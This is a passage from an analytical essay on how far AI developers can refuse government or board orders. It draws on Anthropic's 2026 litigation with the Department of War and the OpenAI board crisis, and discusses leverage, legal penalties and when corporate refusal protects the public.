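Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

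On the same day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the military was not using Claude for war activities. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two restrictions the district court described. The article also reports that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the negotiations collapsed.

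The department could exclude Claude from its systems but could not make Anthropic supply it without restrictions. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the military as a customer. The department never used the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether the act would have forced the company to drop the limits.

### What made orders hold or fail

The staff's threat to leave decided the outcome at OpenAI because it was easy to carry out. Microsoft's offer would have let them continue similar work under Altman, with plenty of computing power. Without it, many might have hesitated to give up valuable shares for their chief executive. Anthropic's engineers could not threaten to leave the Department of War because it did not employ them, but their managers may have worried that some would leave Anthropic if the company gave in to the department.

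The department was in a much stronger position than the OpenAI board because it could turn to other suppliers. The directors oversaw only one company, and its staff were hard to replace. Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies had never raised the concerns it had, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break.

But the government was less willing to do without Claude Mythos and its cyber abilities. In February Trump had said the government would never do business with Anthropic again. By mid-April, according to news reports that the district court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. Amodei was also talking with senior White House officials about possible collaboration. The governor's dilemma would predict this, since the government gained much more from working with Anthropic when no other supplier had an equally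 good model.

Control of money and computing power affected both disputes. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but Microsoft could give him the means to start again. Anthropic had enough money from other sources to survive the loss of its military business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report, says that the company raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale, about 400 times the maximum value of its 2025 military agreement, though it also reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion had cost it billions of dollars. A government that owned the data centres would have much more power over a developer than one that was only a customer.

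In February, Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand that it accept the military's contract terms, which no law required it to do. But in June it immediately obeyed the Commerce Department's export-control letter, which was legally binding. This is only one case, but it suggests that a developer may obey a clear legal order even while it fights the same government in court.

A developer is more likely to refuse an order if it doubts that the penalty for refusing is legal. Suppose obeying would cost the developer $10 million and the penalty is $50 million. If the developer thinks courts have a one in ten chance of upholding the penalty, the expected cost of refusing is $5 million, so it will refuse. If it thinks the chance is even, the expected cost is $25 million, so it will obey. An overseer may therefore get more obedience from a moderate penalty that will clearly survive in court than from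 a drastic one that might not.

The effect of public support is harder to judge. OpenAI's directors gave outsiders little reason to support them, and most of the pressure they faced came from people with a direct interest in the company. In Anthropic's case, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Despite these briefs, the department did not withdraw the designation and the appeals court did not overturn it. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation, saying it was reluctant to interfere with military purchasing during a war.

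### When refusal protects the public

A developer's ability to refuse can also protect people from a bad overseer, like the overly powerful official Harris and Harris fear. That official would find it harder to spy on the whole population if the engineers who understood the system refused to help. The law may also be slow to forbid a new kind of abuse, so a lawful use of AI can still be unacceptable. Anthropic made roughly this argument about mass surveillance.

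But one company's refusal often achieves little. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The military continued the project with other companies. OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War had a similar effect in 2026, although OpenAI said its deal included safeguards of its own. Refusal protects much better when all the leading developers agree on a limit, but a group of companies that could refuse the government together would also be very powerful.

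Developers can use the same power against a good overseer. OpenAI's employees may have been right to support Altman, but they could have done the same if he had been hiding a serious danger. Johansen and Kruck note that heavy reliance on private experts gives power to people who are not accountable to voters. If AI systems take over more of the engineers' work, a threat to resign will matter less, whether the engineers want to resist a dictator or a responsible regulator.

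The law could keep some of the benefit by protecting developers who decline work and punishing those who refuse to stop it. A company that declines to help with surveillance leaves the government free to look elsewhere, but one that continues a dangerous training run after an order to halt exposes everyone to the risk. An overseer would still have difficulty with orders that need the staff's willing help. She can cut off a data centre's power without the engineers' consent, but if she orders them to spend six months looking for hidden dangers in a model, she has to rely on them to look hard.
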